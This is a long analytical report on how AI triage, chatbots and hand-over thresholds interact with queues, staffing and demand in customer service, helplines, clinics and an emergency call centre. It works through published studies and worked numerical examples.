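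Of the 11,069 chats that the AI took on, 65 per cent ended in a hand-over to the worker. Monitoring software triggered most of these hand-overs, either because the problem was beyond the AI (a technical hand-over) or because the customer sounded frustrated. In other cases the worker stepped in first. The AI closed 35 per cent of the chats it took on by itself, or about 2 per cent of all chats.

Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows the differences.

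| How the AI's chat went | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Return contacts within seven days | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI closed it alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.6 points fewer | 0.86 lower |
| Technical hand-over | 44% | 21% longer | 0.4 points more | 0.01 lower |
| Hand-over after frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6.0 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer | 0.52 lower |

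The paper gives different percentages for chat length, such as 64.6 per cent shorter for chats the AI closed, because it reports differences in logarithms. The table converts these to ordinary percentages. Among the differences in return contacts, only the rise after frustration is clearly more than chance would explain.

Customers thus returned no more often after chats closed by the AI than after similar chats with a worker, which is better than the one in five assumed for the advice line. But customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem after 43 per cent of all chats, so its starting point was poor. A customer who gave up also counts as a success on this measure. The lower ratings suggest that people were less satisfied even when they didn't return, but this evidence is weaker because only 17 per cent of chats received a rating.

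Matching chats on characteristics such as the issue category and the customer's history can't fully correct for differences in difficulty. The chats the AI closed were probably easier than their matches, and the chats it handed over were probably harder, so the 48 per cent saving and the 21 per cent delay are both likely to be overestimates.

Comparing all suitable chats across the two randomised groups avoids the problem. With the AI, chats were about 15 per cent shorter and customers rated them 0.41 points lower. The rate of return contacts was 2.3 percentage points higher, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The main estimate is compatible with anything from no increase to about five extra returns per 100 chats.

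Chat length is also an imperfect measure of handling time, because it includes the AI's part of the conversation. Workers still sent an average of ten messages after a technical hand-over, compared with 14 in the average chat across the whole trial. The comparison is rough because the average chat may have been harder, but it suggests that workers still have to handle most of a normal conversation after a hand-over.

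Customers were worst off when they were handed over after becoming frustrated. The monitoring software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Workers then replied a little more slowly than after a technical hand-over, sent fewer messages and suggested fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think that workers put in less effort because the case seemed hopeless. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier, and ratings dropped less.

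### The gain for other requests

The AI also affected the 94 per cent of chats in which it took no part. In the AI group these were 1.8 per cent shorter, about eight seconds on an average chat of just under eight minutes, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. Workers switched away from them less often and spent six seconds less per chat on other conversations. Because there were so many of these chats, the eight seconds probably saved more time in total than the AI's own chats did. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the AI freeing workers' attention. Pay may also have contributed, because under the new process a quality bonus applied to these chats but apparently not to those suitable for the AI.

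Chats were about 3 per cent shorter overall, with no clear change in ratings or return contacts. The trial did not measure how long customers waited for a worker. If staff time fell by the same 3 per cent, the mean wait in the simple single-adviser model at a load of 0.95 would fall from 190 minutes to about 112. In a pool as large as Taobao's, with some 38,000 workers, waits would change little unless the pool was running almost at full capacity. The AI was a 2024 system, and a current one would probably close more chats by itself.

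Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, reach a similar conclusion about freed time. They model a gatekeeper, a first point of contact that settles what it can and passes the rest to a more expensive expert. The model is based on interviews with BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities. In the model, a live agent can try one solution and then either try a second, slower one or transfer the customer. A chatbot tries what its developers have programmed and transfers every failure to the expert without explaining what has happened so far. Customers in the team's survey strongly disliked such abrupt transfers.

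In one example, the best design without a chatbot has three agents who always transfer a customer after the first failed attempt, because an agent who keeps trying turns new customers away. The table shows how profit in each period changes when the firm adds a chatbot that resolves about 30 per cent of its requests.

| Design | Agents | After a first failure, agents | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | transfer | 1.70 |
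| Chatbot added | 3 | transfer | 2.40 |
| Chatbot added, agents keep trying | 3 | try again | 2.70 |
| Best design | 2 | try again | 2.82 |

Customers who speak to an agent get better service after the change, because the agent now has time to finish the job. The firm could keep all three agents if it accepted slightly less profit. This result depends on wages and the cost of training the chatbot. When Dada and colleagues raised wages and made training more expensive, the best design had a single agent who always transferred. With high wages and cheap training, the best design had no agents.

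The example measures profit, and customers who find the agent busy are turned away at once, so it can't forecast waits. It shows that a service needs to change its own rules to get the full benefit of deflection. For instance, a helpline that told counsellors to keep calls short because of the queue could relax that rule when the queue shrinks. Longer calls would use up some of the capacity the AI freed, so a forecast should include them.

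### Deciding how much the AI should take on

A service can also vary how much it spends on the AI. In the model by Montanari and colleagues, the chatbot's chance of resolving a request rises in direct proportion to the amount spent. For each request, the system chooses how much to spend and, at the same time, which type of request the member of staff should work on. It weighs the chatbot's cost against the current backlog, so a long queue justifies spending that would be wasteful when the queue is short.

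The system learns from experience how good the chatbot is at each type of request and how long staff take to handle it, starting from optimistic estimates so that it tries options it knows little about. The team proves that the total gap in performance between this system and one that knew everything from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average gap per request shrinks towards zero. Their tests used only invented data. The proof also depends on every failure showing up immediately, but a real chatbot records its worst failures as successes, and these may take days to come back.

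### Helplines where the AI answers first

On a crisis line, talking to the AI may itself help the caller. *When AI Listens First* (2026) models a mental-health helpline where a language model speaks to every caller, offers emotional support, and decides whom to pass to a counsellor. Its main result is that more accurate triage or better conversation does not necessarily improve the helpline's performance once congestion and callers who give up are taken into account.

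A small example, separate from that paper, shows how making an AI better at conversation can make things worse. Twelve people an hour call a line with one counsellor, and two of them are at high risk. The AI passes on all the high-risk callers who stay on the line and, to be safe, 40 per cent of the others. Calls to the counsellor last ten minutes on average, and callers are willing to queue for an average of 30 minutes. The Erlang A model gives the abandonment rate for two versions of the AI, one awkward and one that people like talking to.

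| | Awkward AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk callers who hang up on the AI | 10% | 5% |
| Other callers who hang up on the AI | 50% | 10% |
| Callers passed to the counsellor per hour | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Share of these who give up in the queue | 17% | 26% |
| High-risk callers who reach the counsellor | 74% | 71% |

The better AI keeps more high-risk and low-risk callers on the line, and the counsellor speaks to more people. But most of the additional callers are at low risk, and the longer queue drives away more high-risk callers than the better conversation retains. More sensitive triage has a similar drawback, since each additional caller it passes on lengthens the queue. The helpline could avoid most of the damage by putting high-risk callers first or by reducing false alarms. The example also leaves out any benefit that other callers may get from talking to the AI, which could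 outweigh the loss.

*When AI Listens First* also covers how developers should divide limited effort between triage and emotional support. Under mild conditions, the best choice is to put all of it into one or the other, depending on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other. All-or-nothing answers like this usually arise when the returns to effort diminish little. A developer whose triage had nearly stopped improving would have good reason to work on emotional support as well, so a helpline should measure whether more effort still improves its triage before following the advice.

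*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) proposes offering an AI to clients who are willing to talk to one, with a person available if needed, and sending the rest to a counsellor. The proposal follows a study of an AI assistant for counsellors at a text-based crisis service in India, where nearly all the counsellors accepted the tool. The study did not compare counsellors using the assistant with an AI working alone, so it provides no evidence on how clients who chose the AI would fare. Those clients would probably not be typical. If people with milder problems were more willing to use the AI, the counsellors' remaining conversations would be longer and harder, as on the advice line.

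A helpline may also answer more people without preventing more deaths. Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, studied the introduction of 988, the short number for the American crisis line. States with the largest earlier gaps in capacity answered more calls, and a larger share of them within the state. Suicide deaths did not fall detectably, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run. The study covered an expansion of human capacity, and benefits other than survival matter too, but the result is a reason not to convert a rise in answered calls directly into lives saved when forecasting an AI's effect.

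### Support for people on waiting lists

An AI that closes no requests can still reduce the harm of waiting by supporting people until staff are free. *From Waitlists to Well-Being*, by Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, models a mental-health clinic that offers patients a supervised chatbot while they wait for therapy. Some patients recover and leave the list, fewer give up, and each week of waiting does less harm. The support has a fixed weekly cost for each diagnosis and a small supervision cost per patient. The model therefore determines which diagnoses should get the chatbot, as well as which patients therapists should see first.

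The main case is an outpatient clinic run by the US Veterans Health Administration, with 50 therapists. Every week 81 patients arrive with depression, 57 with anxiety and 113 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A course of therapy takes 12 to 14 sessions, and patients miss 18 per cent of their appointments. Treating everyone would take about 98 therapists, so the load, the ratio of therapists needed to therapists available, is almost 2.

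In the best policy, therapists see PTSD patients first, then those with depression, and both the depression and anxiety patients get AI support while they wait. With a year in full health valued at $100,000, the clinic's net benefit rises by 210 per cent. Matching that without the AI would take 48 more therapists, enough to treat everyone. With 40 therapists or fewer, all three groups should get AI support, and with more than 95 nobody needs it.

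The headline figures don't show that nobody with anxiety sees a therapist under this policy. PTSD patients occupy 41 of the 50 therapists and depression patients the other nine, so anxiety patients get only AI support. This loses little value in the model, where a completed course of therapy for anxiety is worth $9,000 and AI support alone is worth about $8,600.

Three assumptions produce that near-equality. The first is that 6 per cent of supported patients recover each week and benefit as much as if they had finished therapy. The second is that only 0.05 per cent give up each week, compared with 4 per cent without support. The third is that support removes 90 per cent of the weekly harm of waiting. Under these assumptions, 99 per cent of the patients who never see a therapist eventually recover. Cai and colleagues derived the recovery rate from studies in which chatbot users' symptoms improved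 over a few weeks, but patients can improve and still need therapy. The team tested changes of only 5 per cent in its inputs, a narrow range for figures this uncertain.

Their formulas make it easy to try less favourable assumptions. The table keeps the 90 per cent reduction in harm but varies the assumption about what happens to patients who leave the list.

| Patients on AI support | Rise in net benefit | Extra therapists needed to match it without AI |
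|---|---|---|
| 6% leave each week, nearly all recovered | 210% | 48 |
| 6% leave each week, half of them recovered | about 145% | about 30 |
| 4% leave each week, none recovered | about 75% | about 15 |

AI support is worthwhile in every row because the clinic is so short of therapists that many patients would otherwise get no help. But the number of therapists it can replace depends heavily on how many patients have truly recovered when they leave. A clinic's records would count everyone who left the list the same way, so the clinic would need to contact a random sample of them a few months later and ask how they were.

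## Checking and hand-over when staff are busy

Most services that use AI triage have staff check its work or take over requests it can't handle. The error rate that matters to callers is the combined rate of the AI and the staff. This rate changes with the length of the queue, because busy staff check less and take on fewer cases. Testing the software alone therefore won't measure it, and a pilot in a quiet month won't show what it is when staff are busy.

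Research on patent examiners suggests that time pressure weakens checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, cites research showing that when promotions cut the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Health care studies have more often warned about this problem than measured it. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 31 of 140 studies raised concerns about patient safety, including the worry that clinicians short of time accept wrong suggestions or barely check them.

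### Which drafts to check

Bartolucci and Vivo, who described the variance wedge, show that even a reviewer who sensibly weighs the trade-offs will check less when the queue is long, so checking less is not necessarily careless.

In their model, the reviewer glances at an AI draft and estimates the risk that it contains an error. Checking it takes time, which has a cost per hour, and lowers the remaining risk at a rate that depends on the reviewer's skill. With a skill of 2 per hour, half an hour of checking removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, and the next half-hour removes 63 per cent of what is left. The first minute of checking is therefore the most useful. If even that minute costs more than it saves, the reviewer should pass the draft unchecked. This gives the rule

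check only if risk > cost of reviewer time / (skill × cost of an escaped error).

A reviewer who does check a draft should stop once the remaining risk falls to the same threshold, so every checked draft still carries that level of risk.

Each extra minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays everything behind it in the queue. Longer checks lengthen the queue, so each extra minute causes more total delay, which in turn shortens the checks. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the check length, queue length and delay per extra minute that are consistent with one another.

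In the example, 0.75 tasks arrive every hour throughout, and only the mix of drafts changes. The average draft's chance of containing an error is 40 per cent in the ordinary mix and 69 per cent in the riskier mix. The threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The last column shows what the same formulas give if the reviewers face the riskier mix but keep the old threshold.

| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix | Riskier mix, old threshold |
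|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.106 | 0.329 | 0.106 |
| Average checking time per draft | 32 min | 21 min | 54 min |
| Drafts passed unchecked | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Drafts that leave with an error | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Load | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Average wait | 45 min | 106 min | 167 min |

A draft with a 50 per cent risk gets 46 minutes of checking in the ordinary mix and 13 in the riskier one. A draft with a 20 per cent risk gets 19 minutes in the ordinary mix and none in the riskier one. With the same skill, the reviewers catch about 77 per cent of all errors in the ordinary mix and 54 per cent in the riskier one.

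Keeping the old threshold holds errors at about one draft in nine but adds an hour to the average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that an escaped error is as bad as four hours of waiting, which makes the higher threshold slightly better. If an escaped error were as bad as five or more hours of waiting, the old threshold would be better.

These figures are invented, and few services would deploy software that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The example also assumes that reviewers judge each draft's risk correctly at a glance, which real reviewers won't always do. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Arrivals stay constant in the example, but in practice difficult cases often come in a rush, as in peak-hour customer service, and a rush would raise the threshold further.

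### A hand-over threshold for one adviser

When an AI can close requests itself, the service needs a rule for which ones staff see. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) was among the first models of this choice to account for reviewers' limited capacity, with content moderation as an example. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, adds that managers have to set the hand-over rule and staffing together, because a stricter rule sends staff more cases and waits rise steeply near full load. It therefore treats whether a human is really in the loop as "a measurable property of the queueing system".

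The advice line with one adviser and ten-minute calls shows how a threshold can follow the queue. Suppose that the AI estimates the chance that each request is urgent, and that a miss is again as bad as 600 minutes of waiting. If b people are already talking to the adviser or waiting, a new request will take an average of (b + 1) × 10 minutes to finish. Considering only that person's delay, the AI should hand over the request if

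risk × 600 > (b + 1) × 10, which means risk > (b + 1) / 60.

Later callers wait longer too. If handed-over requests keep the adviser busy half the time, the total delay is twice as long, because the extra work delays each caller in turn until the adviser catches up. The threshold is then (b + 1) / 30.

| People already with the adviser or waiting | Threshold, counting only this person's delay | Threshold, counting later callers too |
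|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 11 | 20% | 40% |

A request with an 8 per cent chance of being urgent goes to the adviser if at most three people are ahead of it under the more lenient rule, or at most one under the stricter rule. The best threshold probably lies between the two, because fewer requests will reach the adviser later on if the threshold is higher.

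These thresholds assume that staff take requests in order of arrival. If they took the riskiest requests first, a new high-risk request would wait behind fewer others, and the AI could hand over more high-risk requests.

### Deferring to experts with a backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, tested a more complete version of this rule. A language model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system passes the question to a queue for human experts, who are always right, if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the future cost of one more question in the queue. Otherwise, it gives the model's answer. As the queue grows, the system accepts answers that are less likely to be right.

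The system isn't given the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence and learns it only from the questions that experts have answered. The team compared it with a rule that learns in a similar way but ignores the queue, using 50,000 questions drawn from a set of medical exam questions. The score is the extra penalty compared with a perfect rule that is given the AI's accuracy from the start, where a wrong answer adds 1 to the penalty.

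| Chance that experts finish a question before the next arrives | Extra cost, rule that follows the queue | Extra cost, rule that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 10,060 |
| 50% | 70 | 2,680 |
| 100% | 113 | 158 |

When experts were slow, ignoring the queue did as much harm as one extra wrong answer for every five questions. When experts were fast enough to prevent any queue, the remaining gap between the rules reflected only how cautiously each one learned. On school maths problems, which the same AI answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, the system rarely needed the experts, and the gap was also much smaller (100 against 224, over 100,000 questions).

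A separate test on simulated questions shows how much staffing can affect the combined error rate. The AI alone was right 68 per cent of the time. With expert support, accuracy was 77 per cent when the experts were slow and 99 per cent when they handled every question immediately.

### When the software becomes less reliable

An AI's accuracy can also drop suddenly, for example when a new kind of request appears, and fixing it may take hours or weeks. Wang and Rachev call these periods drift. Their rule hands over a case if the expected cost of the software's error is at least the review fee plus the shadow price of capacity, which is the rise in all future costs from adding one case to the queue. This threshold rises with the backlog, and drift lowers it only while the higher cost of errors outweighs the extra future congestion.

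One paper simulated content moderation with ten posts arriving each minute and five reviewers who can each handle 1.2 posts a minute. That gives a total capacity of six posts a minute, though the paper gives 7.5. In the simulation, drift starts about every 20 minutes, lasts about five minutes and doubles the cost of errors.

| Rule | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
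| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Follows the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Follows the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold did badly because it was far too high and left the reviewers almost idle. On the stated figures, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would send them 4.2 posts a minute and cost about 23 in errors, fees and delay, less than any rule in the table. An optimal rule should never cost more than a fixed one, so the reported costs probably contain a mistake, and the comparison is weak evidence for following the queue. The last two rows are more useful, since they suggest that also reacting to drift nearly halves severe errors for about the same cost.

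### Switching a chatbot on

Montanari and colleagues, whose chatbot has one member of staff behind it, weigh the chatbot's cost against the backlog. This leads to an on/off rule, in which the chatbot takes a request if

weight of that type × chatbot's estimated success rate × number of that type waiting ≥ cut-off.

The weight is the penalty for leaving a request of that type unfinished. The team sets the cut-off at the square root of the total number of requests, so it is 100 for 10,000 requests. For one type in their simulation, with a weight of 2.3 and a success rate of 82 per cent, the chatbot would start only when 54 requests were waiting. For another type, which the chatbot resolves a quarter of the time, it would start only at 445. These numbers are so high because the model includes penalties for using the chatbot and for requests still unfinished at the end, but not for the time people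 wait in between. A helpline that used the rule would need a much lower cut-off.

The rule beat two alternatives, a chatbot that is always on and one that is always off, but both are weak baselines. With the chatbot off, the simulated load would be about 2.5. In both alternatives, the member of staff also chooses which type to work on without looking at the queues and, under the paper's definition, could keep working on a type that has nobody waiting.

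Saketos and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that hand-over should depend on the queue, because the method they compared theirs with ignored the queue but was otherwise capable. All three models also assume that staff make no mistakes, however long the queue. But Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers check less as the queue grows, and workers at Alibaba seemed to put less effort into chats they took over from frustrated customers. Handing a request to a busy team probably protects the caller less than these models assume, which is another reason to keep the queue short.

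### New Orleans's rule for crash calls

The emergency call centre in New Orleans has used a simple rule of this kind since autumn 2023. Its director, Karl Fasold, told a local radio station that each car accident brings 20 or more calls (Audacy, *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*). The centre takes more than a thousand emergency calls a day (Tyler 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*), so a single crash can account for up to 2 per cent of them, probably within minutes.

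The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the centre, sets out the rule in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI answers only if all operators are busy, someone has already reported a crash that responders know about, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of it. The AI asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the call to the queue for an operator. Callers who say yes hear that the centre knows about the accident and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, but may otherwise hang up. The centre records every call.

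Under this rule, every call goes to a person unless all operators are busy, in which case the AI may screen calls that are very likely to be duplicates. This is still cautious, because someone has already received the first report of the crash, and a caller with a different emergency only has to say no. Tyler notes that speech recognition may fail on strong accents. If the AI misses a "yes", the caller is simply sent to an operator. It is more dangerous if the AI hears a "yes" that the caller never said, or if a caller says yes and hangs up without mentioning that a car is now on fire.

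OPCD says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but its explanation gives no error rates or time savings. Fasold writes in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the centre won't extend the tool to other calls until it can ensure that the tool works. A rule covering more types of call would be harder to make safe, since few other emergencies produce 20 calls about the same event.

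### What to log

A service's error rate can be much higher at busy times than its average suggests. If 1 per cent of requests go wrong in quiet hours and 6 per cent in the busiest fifth of the service's work, the average is 2 per cent. A service should therefore divide its records into load bands, for example below 0.7, from 0.7 to 0.9 and above 0.9, and report the error rate, the time per check and the share of requests passed unchecked for each band.

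Managers need to track the share of drafts passed unchecked, the share leaving with an error and the length of checks, because each measure can mislead alone. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the share passed unchecked fell from 25 to 10 per cent while the share leaving with an error more than tripled. A manager who tracked only unchecked drafts would have thought that scrutiny had improved, and would have missed the warning sign that checks had become shorter.

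To produce these figures, the service should record, for every request, how many others were waiting when it arrived, the AI's risk estimate, the threshold at that moment, the minutes staff spent on the request and any later correction. The random sample of unchecked requests has to be large enough to compare load bands. Staff would need to check about 770 requests in each of two bands to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 1 to 3 per cent between them.

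The sample also shows whether the threshold is set correctly. Saketos and colleagues tried a version of their system that relied on its early estimates of the AI's accuracy. If the AI happened to do well at first at some level of confidence, the system stopped sending those questions to experts and never detected the error. In 100 runs of one test, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658. Confidence was also a poor guide to risk on the medical questions, where the AI was right only 79 per cent of the time when all 20 answers agreed.

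Random checks also help if people try to get round the rule. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that fraudsters who learn the threshold can aim just below it, and suggest making checks partly unpredictable.

### People who call at busy times

If the threshold changes with the length of the queue, two people with the same problem can be treated differently because they called at different times. The timing isn't always chance, since some people can only call after work, when many others do too, and a heatwave or an epidemic makes a service busy because more people are in danger. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the riskier period had three times as many errors per draft.

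A fixed threshold doesn't fully protect these callers either, because they wait longer and some will give up before anyone sees their request. In the same example, keeping the old threshold lengthened the average wait from 106 minutes to 167. The strength of the objection depends on how bad an error is compared with a delay. It is strong for a crisis line, where wrongly closing a request can lead to a death, and weak for a company handling questions about deliveries.

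A service can also put a ceiling on the threshold, so that staff see every request above a certain risk however long the queue. Wang and Rachev show how to test whether staff can keep up with a ceiling, by working out how many cases it obliges them to see in normal periods and in drift, and averaging the two according to how common each is. Suppose their moderators had to see every post with a score above 0.3 in normal periods and above 0.2 in drift. They would have to review 4.2 posts a minute normally and 6.6 in drift, or 4.7 on average. They can review six a minute, so they could keep up overall, although a backlog would build up during each spell of drift. With ceilings of 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be seven, and no threshold within those ceilings could keep the queue under control. The service would then have to hire more reviewers, accept fewer posts or admit that it can't meet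 its own standard.

*SARC* recommends "a fail-safe, not a fail-degraded, default" when reviewers are overloaded. This is easier to apply to an AI agent waiting for permission to make a payment, because delaying a payment usually does little harm. Delaying a caller may do a lot of harm, so a service has to decide in advance which requests can safely wait and which can safely be handled without a person.

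Staff can recover some of the lost protection later. A benefits office that raises its threshold at noon can wait until the queue is shorter, then have staff review the requests it closed, starting with the riskiest, and ring back anyone whose request the AI should have handed over. This works where harm takes days to develop, as with a wrongly refused claim, but not for a stroke or a fire.

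## Demand that rises when access gets easier

The forecasts for the advice line have so far assumed that 5.7 requests arrive every hour, with or without the AI. That assumption works fairly well for radiology, where a shorter reading queue gives patients little reason to have another scan, but badly for a service that people contact themselves. When waits get shorter, or a chatbot starts answering at midnight, more people get in touch, which adds back some of the work that the AI removed.

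### Where the extra requests come from

Some of the extra demand comes from people who had given up. NHS 111 is the English health service's telephone line for urgent problems that aren't emergencies. In 2022, callers ended nearly 3.7 million of its 20.6 million calls before speaking to an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*. If they had all stayed on the line, advisers would have had about 22 per cent more calls to answer, even with the same number of people ringing. The real increase would be smaller, because some of those callers probably rang back and got through.

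Other requests come from people who would otherwise have managed alone. American research on telephone health services found that most consultations were new use and did not replace a visit. Some people also contact a service twice about the same problem, for example by filling in an online form and then ringing to check that somebody has read it.

All of these requests use an adviser's time in the same way, so the queueing formulas treat them alike, but their value is very different. It is a benefit when someone with a worrying symptom finally gets through, even though the queue gets longer. A duplicate request delays other people and helps nobody. Someone who would have recovered anyway may be glad of the reassurance, but when the service is near full load, their request can add hours of waiting for others.

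### How much growth the advice line can absorb

In the deflection example, the AI closes the simplest 30 per cent of requests and one in five of those people come back. Each new request then takes, on average,

0.7 × 12.14 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 15 = 9.4 minutes

of the adviser's time. The mean squared handling time, worked out per request in the same way, is 233. If a is the number of requests arriving per minute, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

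wait = 233 × a / (2 × (1 − 9.4 × a)).

At 5.7 requests an hour, a is 0.095 and the wait is 104 minutes, down from 210 before the AI. Setting the wait back to 210 and solving for a gives

a = 420 / (233 + 420 × 9.4) = 0.1005,

or 6.03 requests an hour. That is 5.7 per cent more than before (the matching digits are a coincidence). The queue grows without limit when 9.4 × a reaches 1, at 6.38 requests an hour, which is 12 per cent more.

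| Growth in requests | Requests per hour | Load | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.70 | 0.893 | 104 |
| 2% | 5.81 | 0.911 | 127 |
| 5% | 5.99 | 0.938 | 187 |
| 5.7% | 6.03 | 0.944 | 210 |
| 8% | 6.16 | 0.964 | 337 |
| 10% | 6.27 | 0.982 | 689 |
| 12% | 6.38 | 1.00 | grows without limit |

Only growth in demand that the AI causes counts against it. If demand had been going to rise by 5 per cent anyway, the line without the AI would have a load of 0.9975 and much longer waits than the line with it.

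The table also assumes that the new requests are like the old ones. A chatbot may mostly attract simple questions that it can close on its own, each of which takes only three minutes of the adviser's time on average. Or it may encourage people with long, complicated problems to come forward.

| New requests are | Wait returns to 210 minutes at | Queue grows without limit at |
|---|---|---|
| All simple | 18% growth | 38% growth |
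| The usual mix | 5.7% growth | 12% growth |
| All harder ones | 4.4% growth | 9.3% growth |

Demand also depends on the wait. Suppose requests rise by 0.5 per cent for every ten minutes that the wait falls. After first dropping from 210 minutes to 104, the wait settles at about 146, with 3.2 per cent more requests. If people respond only to the wait, this growth can shrink the gain but not remove it, because a wait as long as the old one would bring no extra requests.

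An always-open channel can stop a long queue for the adviser from putting people off, because they can message a chatbot without queuing first. This part of the growth can then continue past 5.7 per cent. In practice, the queue would stop growing once enough people gave up, and the service would be losing callers again.

### Trials of triage by telephone

The best-designed studies of how triage changes demand predate today's AI and used much simpler software. They are evidence about adding a triage step in general.

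ESTEEM was a cluster randomised trial, meaning it assigned whole general practices, not individual patients, to each method of handling requests for same-day appointments. It covered 21,000 patients who had made such requests at 42 English practices. Some practices carried on as usual. In others, either a family doctor (GP) or a nurse using decision software telephoned each patient first. *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research* reports that both kinds of triage increased the number of contacts with the practice over the next 28 days. Only 12 per cent of patients in the nurse-triage group had just one contact. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, a blog analysis of English data by amcunningham72, puts the rise in contacts at 33 per cent and adds that costs were similar and triage appeared safe.

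That 33 per cent does not belong in the growth table because it is closer to the share of people who return. The trial followed people who had already asked for an appointment, so it could not detect new people coming forward. The count also includes the triage call itself, so the design added a contact for most patients. The result does show that a quick first contact often fails to resolve the patient's problem.

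Under "telephone first", a GP telephoned every patient who wanted an appointment. Two companies sold the method and reported that it reduced the use of both GPs and hospitals. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, promoted it based on those reports. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* compared 147 practices that adopted the method with a sample of other practices over time. Patients were seen much more quickly, but the evaluation found no overall reduction in GPs' workload and no evidence of lower hospital costs. Rising demand could explain this, but so could telephone calls taking as much time as they saved, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

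Triage can save work in some places. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK* describes a study by Jiwa and colleagues of one practice with 7,200 patients, where GP calls averaging under two minutes cut demand for face-to-face appointments by 39 per cent. If an appointment takes ten minutes, the practice probably saved time overall, provided few of the patients came back later.

### Online forms and NHS 111 Online

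NHS 111 Online asks people about their symptoms and uses fixed rules to direct them to a service. Its planners saw it as a way to reduce calls to the telephone line. According to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, people completed 661,987 sessions in April 2024. Only 8 per cent ended with self-care advice, while 43 per cent led to primary care, 11 per cent to emergency treatment and 10 per cent to an ambulance.

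These figures can't show whether calls fell, because they don't record whether each person would otherwise have rung, or rang as well. They do show that nearly every session creates work for another service, which a forecast that covers only the telephone line would miss. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* notes that when the telephone line began in four pilot areas, evaluators found more ambulance activity but no significant effect on emergency departments. Later studies disagree about whether the line raises or lowers demand for urgent care.

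General practices have moved quickly to online forms, which staff read and answer. amcunningham72 divided practices into three groups by how many forms they received in February 2026. The first three rows of the table come from about 4,300 practices with telephone data and the last two from about 6,000.

| | Fewest forms | Most forms |
|---|---|---|
| Answered calls plus forms, per 1,000 patients per working day | 20.7 | 25.5 |
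| The same, 8 to 10 a.m. only | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Share of telephone calls arriving 8 to 10 a.m. | 35% | 25% |
| Appointments per 1,000 patients per working day | about 23 | about 25 |
| Patients reporting a good experience | 80% | 74% |

The telephone rush eased in the practices with the most forms, but their total number of contacts was 23 per cent higher. Part of that gap is need that had been hidden, because the measure leaves out unanswered calls and the practices with the fewest forms answered only 52 per cent of their calls between 8 and 10 a.m. In the most deprived fifth of areas, practices with many forms also found a slightly higher share of their patients' cancers through urgent referrals (50.4 against 48.5 per cent), which fits with more patients getting through than before.

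The comparison covers a single month, and practices chose how much to use the forms, so some may have adopted them because demand was already high. The 23 per cent is therefore a useful upper value to try in a forecast, but not an estimate of the forms' effect.

A similar rise followed when Oxfordshire opened a single point of access to child and adolescent mental-health services that accepted online requests. Requests rose from 40 a day in August 2018 to 160 in December, according to *Introducing a single point of access (SPA)*. The fourfold rise probably exaggerates the effect, because schools refer few children during the August holidays. A member of staff estimated that referrals had gone from 30 or 40 a day to between 60 and 100. Even a rise from 40 to 60 a day would exceed the capacity of a service with 12 per cent to spare.

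### Chatbots that take referrals

There is less evidence on AI itself. People can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression, and several of its services take these referrals through a chatbot called Limbic Access. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how the chatbot collects a patient's details and asks standard questions about symptoms, which services don't usually do at referral. A pilot covered 7,176 patients at one provider. Some of the researchers developed the product and have a commercial interest in it.

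A tool like this makes it easier for people to refer themselves, so more may do so, but it also gives the clinician more information at the start, so each referral may take less time. If the AI's notes saved just one minute on each of the harder requests to the advice line, demand would have to grow by about 15 per cent, instead of 5.7 per cent, to return the wait to 210 minutes. A study that reports only the time saved, or only the number of referrals, therefore can't show whether people wait longer.

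AI may also discourage some unnecessary requests. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. More appropriate use can still mean more requests, for example when someone who meant to stay at home learns that they should see a doctor.

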